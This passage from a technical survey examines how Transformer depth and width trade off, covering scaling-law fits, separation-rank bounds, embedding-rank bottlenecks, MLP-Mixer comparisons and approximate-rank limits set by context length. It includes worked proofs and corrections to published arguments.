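The two rules differ by a factor of two at the smallest size and agree at about nine billion parameters, where both give 57 layers. Above that size, they differ in the opposite direction. At a trillion parameters, the constant ratio gives 273 layers and a width of about 17,500.

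The disagreement affects the loss less than the table suggests. Liu and Gore estimate that any ratio of width to depth between about 20 and 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%. The shapes that Levine and colleagues recommended for models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters have ratios from 24 to 169, which are inside this range. Their trillion-parameter shape, with a ratio of 317, is clearly outside it. The small change in loss across this range also explains how Kaplan and colleagues could conclude that shape hardly matters.

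A third study, *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026), suggests the opposite, that depth should grow faster than width. Sun, Yang and colleagues trained networks of 152 shapes, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters. In their fit, the best depth grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.46, and the best width as the number of parameters to the power 0.27. At 50 million parameters, their best network had 40 layers, compared with 16 for Dey and colleagues. Their models processed text byte by byte, with a context of 256 bytes and heads of only four dimensions, and they make no claim about large-scale training. Still, their result shows that the best shape can depend heavily on the setup.

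*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that existing theory can't show that the common practice of keeping the depth-to-width ratio fixed makes the best use of computation. The logarithmic rule is no better justified, because its slope also comes from a fit to trained networks.

### Whether deep networks get a fair comparison

Training settings, rather than separation rank, may explain the finding that small deep networks do worse. The best learning rate and initial weights depend on depth, so a comparison that uses the same settings for all shapes can put deep networks at a disadvantage.

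Dey and colleagues tested this with CompleteP, a set of rules for adjusting the training settings to a network's size. Among other things, it scales down each layer's contribution in proportion to the number of layers. At 1.5 billion parameters, they compared the best shape, with 32 layers, to an extreme one with 179. The extra depth raised the loss by 0.084 under an earlier set of rules that adjusts only for width, and by 0.044 under CompleteP. Poor settings therefore accounted for about half of the 0.084 increase. But the best shape was the same under both sets of rules, so a network can be too deep even when the settings suit it.

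This is a reason to discount the most dramatic recent claim against depth. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, report that at about seven billion parameters, a network with 32 layers reached a loss of 2.298, while one with 64 layers reached a worse loss of 2.417. This would count against the 2020 fit, which puts the best depth at this size near 54 layers. But they trained each shape only once, at the same peak learning rate. The paper also gives two different sizes for the 64-layer network, 6.38 and 7.08 billion parameters. The higher loss could reflect a real disadvantage of the deeper network, badly chosen settings, or both.

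### How trained models use their layers

In the theorems, depth gets its power from composition, in which each layer multiplies together results that earlier layers have already combined. Researchers can check whether trained models work this way by examining their internal computations.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied how a model uses its layers, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on a small set of maths problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. The change was large when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and small when it was in the second half. Skipping second-half layers only at earlier positions in the text barely affected the computation at later positions. They also found no sign that the model uses more layers for questions with more reasoning steps.

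In another test, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors inside a deeper Qwen model from those inside a shallower one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway up one model matched a layer halfway up the other. If the deeper model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, its last layers should have had no good match. They conclude that the deeper model spreads similar computation over more, smaller steps.

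Liu and colleagues reach a similar view from the Pythia models, a family of open models of various sizes. Every layer except the first and last turns a token's vector by a small angle, which is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers in the model. They suggest that many layers make similar estimates with different errors, and that these errors partly cancel when the network adds the estimates.

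This could help explain why the fitted slope is so small. If several layers each add a correction computed from the same earlier result, the separation rank of the total is at most the sum of the corrections' ranks. The rank then grows at most in proportion to the number of layers, rather than its logarithm tripling at each layer. Real layers aren't fully independent, so the exact rank may still be huge, but the terms that depend on long chains of composition could be very small. This explanation remains a guess because nobody has measured those terms in a trained model of realistic size.

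Similarity between layers is weaker evidence of wasted depth than it looks, because residual connections add each layer's output to a running total, and successive totals are bound to resemble each other. Gahtan and colleagues measure "effective depth", which equals the number of layers, L, if the vectors after different layers are unrelated, and 1 if they are all the same up to scaling and rotation. It lies between 1.15 and 2.30 for models with seven billion parameters or more, which have 32 to 64 layers. But even if the layers' updates to the running total were all unrelated, the effective depth would be only 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 at any depth. Fifteen of the sixteen models they tested fall below this reference value, mostly because the updates are correlated.

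The later layers also matter. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of a model affects the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping one in the first half. They also compared 132 open models and found that deeper ones generally performed better, and that depth still predicted performance after controlling for other measures of scale.

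## When vocabulary size or embedding rank limits the bound

A network gains little from its width if the vectors that enter it fill only a few of its dimensions. A model that reads text one byte at a time has 256 possible input vectors, which at a width of 1,024 span at most a quarter of the dimensions. In *Which transformer architecture fits my data?*, Wies and colleagues proved that the separation rank is limited by the width or by the number of dimensions the input vectors span, whichever is smaller. They wanted to explain a 2020 finding by Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI that the best ratio of depth to width is about ten times higher for images and mathematics than for language. Wies and colleagues argued that the difference comes from the small vocabularies used for images rather than from the images themselves.

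### Finding the narrowest point

The embedding matrix holds one column of d_x numbers for each vocabulary item, where d_x is the width. Its rank, r, is at most the smaller of d_x and the vocabulary size V. It can be lower still if designers build the matrix as a product of two thinner ones to save memory. Some image models have no vocabulary and multiply each patch of pixels by a matrix instead. A 16-by-16 patch in three colours has 768 numbers, so r is at most 768.

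The narrowest point is the smallest of r, the width, and H·d_a. H·d_a is the combined size of the heads' vectors inside a layer, and in most Transformers it equals the width.

| Model | Embedding rank, at most | Width | H·d_a | Narrowest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-xxlarge (language) | 128 | 4,096 | 4,096 | embedding matrix |
| ESM-1b (proteins) | 33 | 1,280 | 1,280 | vocabulary |
| ViT-Huge (images) | 768 | 1,280 | 1,280 | image patches |
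| T5-11B (language) | 1,024 | 1,024 | 16,384 | width |

### The theorem and its proof

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem of Wies and colleagues gives, for almost all weights,

L · (min(r, d_x) − H) ≤ log sep ≤ L · min(r, d_x)

Once the width exceeds r, further widening no longer raises the upper bound, but further layers still do.

For the upper bound, each input vector can be written as x = Ez, where E is a fixed matrix and z has r entries. The first layer's weights can absorb E. The output is still a polynomial of degree 3^L, but in r variables per token instead of d_x, so it has fewer distinct monomials. The published proof then groups terms by the powers of these variables, which leaves the gap described earlier. Counting the entries of G avoids the gap here too. G is now E(ZZᵀ)Eᵀ, where Z has the vectors z as its columns, so the output depends on the other tokens only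 through the r(r + 1)/2 distinct entries of ZZᵀ.

At depth 4, this count limits the separation rank to 4,538 if r = 2 and to about 680,000 if r = 3, regardless of the network's width. For almost all weights, the earlier example network of width 10 has a separation rank of at least 11,440 at this depth, so no depth-4 network with embedding rank 2 can reproduce it. This is obvious if the inputs are arbitrary vectors, because the embedding discards most of each vector. But the bound also applies with a vocabulary, where the embedding need not lose information because thousands of tokens can all have different vectors in two dimensions.

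When the vocabulary is small, a shorter argument gives a better bound. Without positional vectors, G is a sum over vocabulary items of a fixed matrix times the number of times that item occurs. The output at position i therefore depends only on the token there and the V counts. At depth L, the logarithm of the number of monomials in these counts is about V·L, which confirms the published rate for byte-level models. This argument doesn't help with ALBERT, which has a large vocabulary and a low-rank embedding. For ALBERT, r(r + 1)/2 is 8,256, more than the width of 4,096, so the entry count doesn't establish a bottleneck.

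The lower bound assumes that H is smaller than r, that L is above log_3(d_x) and, with a vocabulary, that the text is extremely long. The text must be long because tokens can't carry arbitrary numbers. The proof instead encodes a number such as 7 by repeating a token seven times, and the first layer adds up the copies. Wies and colleagues call this a wasteful use of the context and conjecture that a length on the order of r·L/log_3(r) is enough. With 24 layers and a vocabulary of 256 byte tokens, that expression is about 1,200.

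They also assume that the positional vectors have rank 1, as in T5. They tested the effect of this restriction in trained 12-layer networks of width 512. Positional vectors of rank 16 worked as well as unrestricted ones, while rank 1 did about as much harm as reducing the vocabulary's rank to somewhere between 64 and 128.

### Bytes and subwords at width 1,024

A simplified network with width 1,024, 16 heads, 24 layers and no positional vectors has a separation rank of at most about 3^4,700 when its vocabulary is 256 byte tokens. This limit comes from counting monomials in the token counts. With a subword vocabulary of 50,000, the embedding rank r can reach 1,024, and the published construction gives a separation rank above 3^8,500 for almost all weights, provided the text is long enough.

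In absolute terms the subword network gains more from each extra layer, since the leading term L · min(r, d_x) rises by 1,024 instead of 256. But a designer with a fixed number of parameters has to pay for depth with width, and then the byte network gains more. Each shape in this table has about 302 million parameters outside the vocabulary tables:

| Depth | Width | Leading term, bytes | Leading term, subwords |
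|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1,024 | 6,144 | 24,576 |
| 96 | 512 | 24,576 | 49,152 |
| 384 | 256 | 98,304 | 98,304 |

Increasing the depth from 24 layers to 96 quadruples the leading term for bytes but only doubles it for subwords. At a width of 256 or less, the vocabulary makes no difference. The last row is not a sensible design, since trained networks can be too deep, but it shows the direction of the trade-off.

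### Training with restricted embeddings

Wies and colleagues tested the prediction on ordinary Transformers that predict the next token in English text. In the first experiment, they trained 12-layer networks of width 680 with progressively lower input embedding ranks, down to 16. They kept the output matrix separate and at full rank so that a restricted output could not cause any drop in performance. For comparison, they trained full-rank networks with 50 to 75 million parameters.

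The loss rose much faster when they reduced the embedding rank than when they removed the same number of parameters by narrowing the whole network. At rank 16, a network of about 70 million parameters did only as well as a full-rank network 25% smaller. The 25% redundancy they report for ALBERT comes from this result, because ALBERT's ratio of rank to width (128 to 4,096) is close to that of the rank-16 network (16 to 680). They did not retrain ALBERT, so the figure assumes that the effect depends on this ratio and is the same in a much larger model.

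The bottleneck raised the loss in this experiment, but by far less than the theorem would suggest. A network with embedding rank 16 matched one with a width of roughly 590. If the leading term determined the loss, it should have done only about as well as a network with width 16.

The second experiment compared 24-layer and 48-layer networks with equal parameter counts, from 5 to 110 million. With a vocabulary of 257 or 500 tokens, the 48-layer networks began to outperform once the width of the 24-layer networks was close to the vocabulary size, at about 408 for 500 tokens. With 2,000 tokens, the 48-layer networks showed no advantage in this range, where the 24-layer networks reach a width of only about 620.

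A smaller vocabulary also splits text into more pieces, so a sequence of fixed length covers less text, and this could have caused the shift. To rule this out, they kept the 2,000-token vocabulary and restricted the embedding rank to 500. The deeper networks then began to outperform the shallower ones at a width of 504. This is the paper's best evidence, because the models saw the same text and only the rank changed.

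The experiments support the practical advice about embedding rank better than they support the theorem as its explanation. The sequences had 128 tokens, and a function of 64 tokens on each side of the partition has a separation rank of at most V^64. With a vocabulary of V = 500 tokens, the base-3 logarithm of that limit is 362, while the leading term in the theorem's bound on the logarithm is 12,000 for 24 layers at embedding rank 500. The theorem's upper bounds are far above what any function of such short texts can reach, so they don't distinguish between the trained networks.

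### The vocabulary in the earlier depth experiments

Levine and colleagues' depth and width experiments also used a vocabulary of 2,000. This almost certainly didn't affect their fit, though it could in principle have favoured depth. The largest transition width was 824, and only two of the networks they trained, both with six layers, were wider than 2,000. Even if vocabulary size becomes limiting when the width reaches about 80% of it, as in the 500-token experiment, that would happen at a width of about 1,600.

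Wies and colleagues checked this by repeating the comparison of 24 and 48 layers with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The deeper networks began to outperform the shallower ones at nearly the same width as with a vocabulary of 2,000. But vocabulary size could matter for the trillion-parameter forecast, because the forecast width of 30,100 is about the size of a standard subword vocabulary.

### Extra attention heads in T5

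T5-11B is narrowest inside each layer. Its 128 heads of 128 dimensions expand each token to 16,384 numbers, which the layer then maps back to 1,024. Neither the power count nor the entry count includes the number of heads, H, so by these bounds the extra heads add parameters without raising the limit on the separation rank.

Wies and colleagues trained networks of 30 to 70 million parameters in which H·d_a was 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times the width, and chose the best of three depths for each. Performance fell steadily as the ratio rose. A standard network needed about 75% as many parameters to match one with a ratio of 4, as in the three-billion-parameter T5, and about 55% as many to match one with a ratio of 16, as in T5-11B. They concluded that a model of about six billion parameters could have matched T5-11B. The implied 45% redundancy is a rough projection, because T5-11B is more than 150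 times larger than the networks they trained. Google's revised T5 models moved in the recommended direction, with widths of about 2,000 and 4,000 and H·d_a equal to the width.

### Recent byte-level models

One experiment suggests that low embedding rank is not a major handicap for byte-level models. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle, 2026) enriched the input embedding of a 1.7-billion-parameter model by adding learned vectors for short groups of bytes. These vectors had about 70 million parameters, as many as an embedding table for 35,000 subwords, but validation loss improved only slightly. Training on four times as much text per step, or giving the model the subword boundaries, helped much more.

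Their model was about 2,000 wide, so its vocabulary of 256 bytes gave a rank-to-width ratio of about one to eight, a much milder limit than 16 to 680. A small gain is therefore compatible with the earlier experiments. But Gigant and colleagues saw a larger gain in models of 68 million parameters, where the bottleneck theory predicts a smaller one, because smaller models are usually narrower and so lose less to a small vocabulary. A simpler explanation for the larger gain may be that the added parameters are a much larger share of a small model.

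*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared byte models with subword models that had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The byte models reached a lower loss at equal parameter counts but a higher loss at equal training computation. These byte models, too, had extra embeddings for groups of bytes, which raise the input rank above 256, so their success is not evidence against a bottleneck. Running the subword models' layers four times closed most of the gap at equal parameter counts, which suggests that much of the byte models' advantage came from the extra computation that longer sequences require.

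Other recent work studies different aspects of tokenization. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) fits the best model size and amount of data for tokenizers whose tokens average between 1.01 and 6.16 bytes. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) finds that whether a model can do without subwords depends on its training objective, which separation rank does not account for.

Sun and colleagues came closest to testing the predicted shape, using models that read bytes. Their best network had 40 layers, which implies a width of about 320, not far above the 256 possible byte values. That fits the prediction, but they did not train subword models in the same setup, and their very small heads could also have affected the best shape. A direct test would require training both kinds of model at several depths and widths, with and without the extra embeddings.

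### Replacing attention with fixed mixing weights

Separation rank can also be used to compare ways of moving information between positions. An MLP-Mixer, an architecture first used for images, alternates between mixing the numbers within each position and mixing across positions. It uses the same mixing weights for every input, whereas attention computes its weights from the input. In *Transformer Vs. MLP-Mixer*, Navon and Bronstein argue that this makes Mixers exponentially less expressive than Transformers.

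They study a simplified Mixer that squares each number after mixing. If every number entering a layer has separation rank at most k, a weighted sum of n of them has rank at most nk, and its square has rank at most (nk)². A residual connection adds another k. The logarithm of the rank therefore roughly doubles at each layer, and they arrive at

log_3 sep ≤ 2^L · log_3(2H · d_x² · N²)

A Mixer has no heads, so H can be set to 1. For the Transformer, the comparison uses the lower bound of Levine and colleagues, which has a leading factor of 3^(L−2). For sufficiently wide networks, the ratio of the two logarithms grows like (3/2)^L, which is the claimed exponential gap.

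The bounds don't show a gap between Transformers and Mixers at ordinary sizes. For six layers, width 1,024 and 128 positions, the Mixer's upper bound on log_3 sep is about 1,400, while the Transformer's lower bound is 136. Navon and Bronstein's statement that every Transformer of a given depth and size has a higher separation rank than every Mixer requires at least 13 layers and a depth below log_3(d_x). Together, these conditions require a width above 1.5 million. In networks deeper than log_3(d_x), which include nearly all real ones, the Transformer's log-rank grows only linearly with depth, so comparing 3^L with 2^L is not very informative.

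The gap also depends on the Mixer squaring its numbers. An attention layer multiplies three copies of its input, while this Mixer layer multiplies two. If the Mixer cubed its numbers instead, the same argument would give an upper bound with 3^L, and the exponential gap between the bounds would disappear. Navon and Bronstein acknowledge that a Mixer with about 1.58 times as many layers might catch up, since 2^1.58 is about 3.

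Navon and Bronstein trained Mixers of various shapes on two image datasets, CIFAR10 and SVHN, and on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They used nine parameter budgets and averaged over five runs. The best depth was between one and two times log_2 of the width. They contrast this with a ratio of about 0.63 for Transformers, but that number comes from the theoretical threshold, L = log_3(d_x). The transition widths that Levine and colleagues measured give ratios from about 0.8 at six layers to 3.1 at 30, so the best ratio for trained Transformers isn't clearly lower than for Mixers. Navon and Bronstein trained no Transformers for comparison, so their experiments don't measure the difference between the two.

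## Approximate separation rank and the limits set by context length

The upper bounds on a simplified Transformer's separation rank do not depend on the context length N, but the rank that a task requires can grow with N. For any fixed depth and width, such a Transformer therefore cannot perform some tasks exactly once the text is long enough, such as testing whether the two halves of the text are identical. However, a function that needs 10^24 products to reproduce exactly may need fewer than a thousand to reproduce closely, so we also need a version of separation rank that permits some error.

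### How the required rank grows with the text

Suppose a text has N tokens from a vocabulary of V, and let f be 1 if the two halves of the text match and 0 if they don't. There are V^(N/2) possible halves. The table of f, with a row for each first half and a column for each second half, has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its rank is V^(N/2). No function of the text can have a higher rank, because the table has only V^(N/2) rows. Adding one token to each half multiplies the rank of f by V.

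In the running example (width 10 and two heads), the Levine and colleagues formula gives an upper bound of 9.1 × 10^23 at depth 4. With a vocabulary of two tokens, comparing two 80-bit strings requires a rank of 2^80, or about 1.2 × 10^24, which is slightly more. The count based on the entries of G gives a tighter upper bound of 2.9 × 10^18, which is less than the rank of 2^62, or about 4.6 × 10^18, needed to compare two 62-bit strings. So this network cannot test two 62-bit strings for equality, whatever its weights. This is true however we encode the bits as vectors, even if the encoding differs at every position, because the bound holds for arbitrary input vectors.

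For a simplified network with BERT-base's shape and a vocabulary of 30,000, the published bound is about 10^4,700, which rules out exact comparison when each half has more than about 1,050 tokens. The entry count, which has a complete proof, is about 10^115,000 and rules out exact comparison only when each half has more than about 25,700 tokens. Both figures are for networks without a causal mask.

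This is a weak kind of failure, though. A network that gave 0.9 for matching halves and at most 0.1 for all others would also fail to compute f exactly, but rounding its output would always give the right answer.

### Allowing a fixed error

The approximate separation rank of f, written ε-sep(f), is the smallest separation rank of any function that stays within ε of f on every input. The corresponding quantity for a matrix is its ε-rank. Alon, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *The Approximate Rank of a Matrix and its Algorithmic Applications*, define it as the lowest rank of any matrix that matches the given one to within ε in every entry. In symbols,

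ε-rank(M) = min { rank(B) : |B_jk − M_jk| ≤ ε for all j and k }

The grid-tensor method still gives lower bounds when an error of ε is allowed. If g is within ε of f everywhere, then on any grid, the matrix of g's values is within ε of the matrix of f's values in every entry. The rank of g's matrix is at most the separation rank of g, so the ε-rank of f's matrix is a lower bound on ε-sep(f).

Unlike the exact rank, the approximate rank depends on the scale of f. Multiplying f by 1,000 leaves its exact rank unchanged but makes an error of ε a thousand times smaller relative to f. A value of ε therefore means little unless we know how large f's values are.

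It also matters which inputs we allow. Doubling all the inputs of a depth-L simplified network without residual connections multiplies its output by 2 to the power 3^L. Suppose the inputs can be any real vectors, and a function g of rank R stays within ε of the network's output f everywhere. For any t > 0, the function

g(tA, tB) / t^(3^L)

also has rank R, and it stays within ε / t^(3^L) of f. We can make this error as small as we like by increasing t. On any grid, the matrix of f's values is then a limit of matrices of rank at most R, so it has rank at most R too, and so does f. Over unbounded inputs, the approximate separation rank of such a network therefore equals the exact one for every ε. The approximate measure is only useful for bounded inputs, such as the vectors of a finite vocabulary.

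The function exp(xy) has infinite exact separation rank, but its approximate rank can be small. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, the terms of the series 1 + xy + x²y²/2 + … shrink quickly. Stopping after six terms leaves an error of up to 0.0016, and stopping after seven leaves at most 1/7! + 1/8! + …, or about 0.0002. For ε = 0.001, the approximate rank is therefore at most seven. A polynomial of degree 4 in xy with better coefficients lowers this bound to five, with an error below 0.0006. If |xy| can reach 10, the series needs 32 terms for an error of at most 0.001.

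If a function's only values are 1 and −1, we can improve an approximation of it by applying a polynomial. For example, if the approximation t is within 0.1 of the true value, then (3t − t³)/2 is within 0.016 of it. *Quantum and Classical Communication Complexity of Permutation-Invariant Functions* (2024) uses polynomials in this way and bounds how much they increase the rank. Applying a polynomial of degree c to every entry of a matrix of rank r gives a matrix of rank at most (c + 1) · r^c. For such functions, changing ε from one moderate value to another can therefore change the rank polynomially, but not exponentially.

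### Testing equality with a small error

Suppose every possible half-text has its own list of k random signs, each +1 or −1. We compare two halves by multiplying their lists entry by entry and averaging the k results. If the halves are identical, the average is exactly 1. If they differ, it is an average of k random signs, which is usually close to 0. This average is a sum of k products of one-sided functions, so its separation rank is at most k.

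With n possible halves, there are about n²/2 pairs that have to come out close to 0. Malykhin (2024), in *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix*, traces the construction to Kashin's work of 1974 and gives a bound of 2√(ln n / k) on the largest error. It follows that

k = 4 ln n / ε²

signs are enough for an error of ε. For 80-bit strings, ln n is about 55.5. An error of 0.49, which still lets us round to the right answer, needs only 924 signs, compared with an exact rank of 1.2 × 10^24. Because ln n equals (N/2) · ln V, the number of products now grows linearly with the length of the text instead of exponentially.

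The rank also has a lower limit that grows with ln n. Malykhin gives a short proof for an error of 1/3. In the approximating matrix, column j has an entry of at least 2/3 on the diagonal, while every other column has at most 1/3 in that row, so any two columns differ by at least 1/3 in some row. Cubes with sides of 1/3 centered on the columns therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a larger cube with sides six times as long. In k dimensions, the larger cube has room for at most 6^k of them. The rank must therefore be at least log_6 n, which is 31 for 80-bit strings. Alon and colleagues cite a lower bound that also depends on ε, of order log n / (ε² · log(1/ε)), so the random-sign construction is close to the best possible.

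The low rank affects how widespread the errors are, as well as the size of the largest one. Malykhin proves that if the rank is within a constant factor of log n, a fixed proportion of all entries must be of order 1/√k or larger. The approximation therefore gives a noticeable nonzero value to a substantial share of the pairs of texts that don't match, so its errors can't be confined to a few pairs.

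For a very small ε, the saving disappears. *Some upper and lower bounds on PSD-rank* (2014) gives a lower bound of

n / (1 + ε²(n − 1))

for approximations that have exact 1s on the diagonal and values between 0 and ε elsewhere. At ε = 1/√n this is already more than half of n. For 80-bit strings, 1/√n is about 10^−12, whereas ordinary double-precision arithmetic resolves differences of about 10^−16 between numbers near 1. At that precision the equality table keeps practically its full rank, even if its diagonal entries also contain small errors. So the rank collapses because we accept a wrong answer in the first few decimal places, which is reasonable for a yes-or-no question. Rounding errors alone would not cause the collapse.

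The depth-4 network's upper bound of 2.9 × 10^18 is far above 924, so the rank argument no longer rules out an approximate equality test. This doesn't show that the network can perform one, because the random lists are functions of entire half-texts and a network of width 10 may be unable to compute them.

### A function that resists approximation

For two strings of m bits, count the positions where both have a 1, and let the output be +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd. For m = 2, the table is:

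| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 01 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 10 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 11 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns, so they are perpendicular. A square table of +1s and −1s with this property is called a Hadamard matrix. We call this table M and write n = 2^m for its number of rows. Since the rows are perpendicular and each has length √n, all n singular values of M equal √n.

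Like the equality table, M has rank n. But an approximation B within ε of M in every entry still needs a rank of at least

((1 − ε) / (1 + ε))² · n

The proof uses the trace norm of B, which is the sum of its singular values. If we multiply each entry of M by the corresponding entry of B, every product is at least 1 − ε, so the n² products add up to at least (1 − ε)n². To bound this total from above, we use the singular value decomposition to write B as a sum of terms, one for each nonzero singular value. Each term is the singular value times a column vector and a row vector, both of length 1. A term contributes at most its singular value times the largest singular value of M, which is √n. The total is therefore at most √n times the trace norm of B.

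The trace norm is itself limited by the rank. If r numbers have a fixed sum of squares, their sum is largest when they are all equal, so the trace norm is at most √r times the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. That square root also equals the square root of the sum of B's squared entries, which is called the Frobenius norm. No entry is larger than 1 + ε in size, so the Frobenius norm is at most (1 + ε)n. Putting the steps together,

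(1 − ε)n² ≤ √n · √r · (1 + ε)n

and solving for r gives the bound. At ε = 1/3, the rank is still at least a quarter of n. *Quantum and Classical Communication Complexity of Permutation-Invariant Functions* uses the same inequality between the trace norm, the Frobenius norm and the rank.

Alon and colleagues prove the sharper bound (1 − ε²)n by counting eigenvalues, but it can also be proved directly. If B has rank r, it maps n − r mutually perpendicular directions to zero. In each of those directions, M − B acts like M and stretches vectors by a factor of √n. The squared entries of M − B therefore sum to at least (n − r) · n. They also sum to at most ε²n², so n − r is at most ε²n.

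The next table gives the number of products for 80-bit strings. The equality column uses the random-sign construction except at the two smallest errors, and the last column uses the bound of Alon and colleagues.

| Permitted error | Equality | Inner products modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 10^−16 | about 1.2 × 10^24 | about 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 0.001 | at most 2.2 × 10^8 | at least 1.2 × 10^24 |
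| 0.1 | at most 22,181 | at least 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 1/3 | at most 1,997 | at least 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 0.49 | at most 924 | at least 9.2 × 10^23 |

The limit set by context length therefore still holds for inner products when the network only approximates them. With 62-bit strings and an error of 1/3, the required rank is at least 4.1 × 10^18, still above the depth-4 network's limit of 2.9 × 10^18.

Because the direct argument uses only the sum of the squared errors, it also shows that the network does badly on average. Over all pairs of strings, the mean squared error is at least 1 − r/n. For 80-bit strings and a rank of at most 2.9 × 10^18, this is at least 0.999997. A network that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 1, so the example network does almost no better than that on random 80-bit strings, whatever its weights.

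Alon and colleagues show that allowing an error of ε lowers the rank of any n-by-n matrix with entries between −1 and 1 by at least an amount of order ε²n / log n.

### When only the sign matters

If we read a decision off the sign of the output, the values can be as far off as we like, provided they are on the right side of zero. The sign-rank of a table is the lowest rank of any table with the same signs. For equality it is at most 3, whatever the length of the text. Read the two halves as whole numbers a and b, and take

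1/2 − (a − b)² = (1/2 − a²) · 1 + 2a · b + 1 · (−b²)

This is positive if a = b and negative otherwise, but its magnitude reaches about 10^48 for 80-bit strings.

Inner products modulo 2 need a high rank even by this standard. As *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (2026) recounts, Forster proved that the sign-rank of the n-by-n Hadamard matrix is at least √n. For 80-bit strings this bound is about 10^12, too low to rule out the example network, but for 124-bit strings it is 4.6 × 10^18, which is high enough. Therefore, no setting of the network's weights can give the correct sign for every pair of 124-bit strings, which exact separation rank alone could not establish.

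However, *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* also studies a weaker version of sign-rank that tolerates errors, and finds that the Hadamard matrix then needs a rank of at most m^(O(√m · log(1/ε))). For a fixed ε, this grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The paper notes that a random table of signs still needs a rank of order n / log² n with high probability. The conclusion about a particular task can thus depend heavily on the kind of error we accept.

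### The approximate lower bound for Transformers

These examples show what certain tasks require, but not whether a simplified Transformer's own separation rank is still high when we allow an error. In *The Inductive Bias of In-Context Learning*, Levine and colleagues address this with a version of their earlier lower bound that uses an approximate measure, the "effective separation rank", which describes what a function can do at finite precision. They needed this measure to compare texts seen together with texts seen in separate training steps, where many terms are tiny because the learning rate is small.

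Their Theorem 2 concerns a network that receives two sentences in one input. For some setting of the weights, the logarithm of the network's approximate separation rank grows at least in proportion to L · d_x, up to logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as for the exact rank in deep networks. The theorem specifies the permitted error, which shrinks as the network grows.

The proof starts from the matrix in the exact lower bound, with d = (d_x − H)/2 and p = 3^(L−2) as before. Let n be the multiset coefficient binom(d + p − 1, p), and let u_1, …, u_n be vectors of length 1, each with d numbers. The network's outputs then contain the n-by-n matrix

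M_jk = (u_j · u_k)^p

once we divide out a constant in the last layer. The matrix is symmetric, and every diagonal entry is 1 because the vectors have length 1.

The first step is to show that M has many eigenvalues that aren't too small. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which here is n. No eigenvalue is larger than the Frobenius norm F. Suppose r eigenvalues are at least 1/n. The others then contribute less than 1 in total, so n is at most rF + 1, and

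r ≥ (n − 1) / F

Next, Levine and colleagues show that small errors can't remove these eigenvalues. If each entry of M changes by at most 1/(2n²), then the product of M and any vector of length 1 changes by at most 1/(2n). M scales each of the r eigenvectors by a factor of at least 1/n, so the changed matrix can't send any of them to zero.

The published proof concludes from this that the changed matrix has rank at least r, which doesn't follow. A 2-by-2 matrix of four 1s sends neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) to zero, yet its rank is 1, because it sends their difference to zero. We have to show that the changed matrix sends no nonzero combination of the eigenvectors to zero. The same estimate shows this, since M scales the length of every combination of the r perpendicular eigenvectors by a factor of at least 1/n. This is a case of Weyl's inequalities for eigenvalues, and Alon and colleagues use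 a similar inequality in their proof for Hadamard matrices.

It remains to make F small, which requires most off-diagonal entries to be small. Levine and colleagues choose the vectors at random. If p is at least d, the average of (u_j · u_k)^(2p) over random vectors is at most (d + 1)/√n. The average of F² is then at most (d + 1) · n^(3/2), so some choice of vectors satisfies

F ≤ √(d + 1) · n^(3/4)

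(They also apply this average to the diagonal entries, which are always 1. Correcting this adds n to F², which is negligible.) Combining the three steps gives

ε-sep ≥ n^(1/4) / (2√(d + 1)) for ε ≤ 1/(2n²)

In the running example at depth 4, n is 220 and the bound is 0.86, which is uninformative. At depth 6, the exact rank is at least n = 95,284, but the new bound shows only that an approximation with error at most 5.5 × 10^−11 needs at least four products.

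### The error in a network of realistic size

For a Transformer with width 768, 12 heads and 12 layers, d is 378 and p is 3^10 = 59,049. The multiset coefficient is binom(59,426, 377), so n is about 10^990. The theorem guarantees an approximate rank of at least about 10^246, but only for errors up to about 10^−1980.

No ordinary computation has that precision. The diagonal entries of M equal 1, and distinguishing 1 from 1 + 10^−1980 takes about 6,600 binary digits, while double-precision numbers have 53. The smallest positive double-precision number is about 5 × 10^−324, so 10^−1980 would round to zero in this format. Levine and colleagues describe the higher upper bound for jointly read texts as "tight in terms of effective rank", but for a network of this size the theorem shows this tightness only for real-number arithmetic, not for finite precision, which was the reason for introducing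 the measure.

The theorem is also weaker than the exact lower bound because it holds only for some setting of the weights, rather than for almost all of them. With bounded inputs and a fixed ε, it could not hold for almost all weights. If the last layer's output matrices are small enough, every output is within ε of zero and the approximate rank is 0. These weight settings fill a region of positive volume.

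### How much a better proof could gain

The proof makes ε much smaller than it needs to be. The simplest improvement is to count eigenvalues of at least 1/2 instead of at least 1/n. The remaining eigenvalues then add up to at most n/2, so the proof gives the same lower bound on the rank, but the permitted error rises to 1/(4n), or about 10^−991.

The argument we used for Hadamard matrices does much better. If B is within ε of M in every entry, its diagonal adds up to at least (1 − ε)n, and its Frobenius norm is at most F + εn. The sum of the diagonal is at most the trace norm, which is at most the square root of the rank times the Frobenius norm. Therefore

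ε-rank(M) ≥ ( (1 − ε) / (ε + F/n) )²

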